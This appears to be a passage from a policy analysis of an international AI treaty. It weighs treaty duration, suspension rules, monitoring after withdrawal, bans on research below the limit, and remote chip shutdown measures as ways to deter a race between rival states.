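**Short terms.** Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out what conditions must be met before states can safely loosen the limit. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke warns that developers who expect it to end will use the last months to prepare. Requiring governments to say six months before expiry whether they will renew could reduce the surprise.

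A treaty might phase in its duties, requiring declarations in the first year, inspections in the second and a limit on training in the third. A state that left in the first year would have given up very little, which makes joining easier. But its rival would have gained little assurance by then, and compute would become more productive during the two years before the limit applied.

Suspension lets a state respond to cheating without ending the agreement. This is useful because accusations can be wrong, and a suspended treaty is easier to restore than one that has ended. But a state that wants to race could invent a violation, suspend the agreement, and start training the same day. Requiring states to present evidence and wait 30 days before suspending would make that harder, though it would also give a state that really was cheating another month.

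An AI treaty should also limit which duties a state may suspend. An injured state could resume training, but the monitoring equipment would stay on so that each side could see how far the other had gone. Russia did the reverse when it suspended New START in 2023. It stopped sharing data and allowing inspections but said it would keep to the limits on warheads, and the United States could no longer check that promise on site.

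Monitoring could also continue after a country withdraws. Huikuri (2023) notes that the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves. An AI treaty could require a departing state to keep admitting inspectors for, say, one year. A government that had decided to race ahead on AI might turn them away, but the refusal would itself warn the other parties.

**Research below the limit.** Permitted research keeps teams together, which shortens the restart for the state left behind as much as for the one that leaves the agreement. But researchers also keep finding better methods, which weaken the limit and would speed up any later race. The draft treaty would therefore ban most research that makes general-purpose AI more capable.

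Putting shared equipment in a third country gives the longest delay, because the host could seize the chips if a member withdrew. Scher and colleagues also suggest switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. These measures would strongly deter countries from leaving. But during an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan, a rival could also use them to cut off the AI that hospitals and banks rely on, so neither government is likely to accept them soon.

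Two rivals could reasonably start with an agreement that lasts a few years, requires six months' notice to leave, permits some research and continues monitoring for a year after exit. If the permitted research let each side restart within three months, a state that left openly would gain no head start. It might still gain one by breaking the rules during the notice period, so inspectors would need to watch a state most closely after it announced it was leaving.
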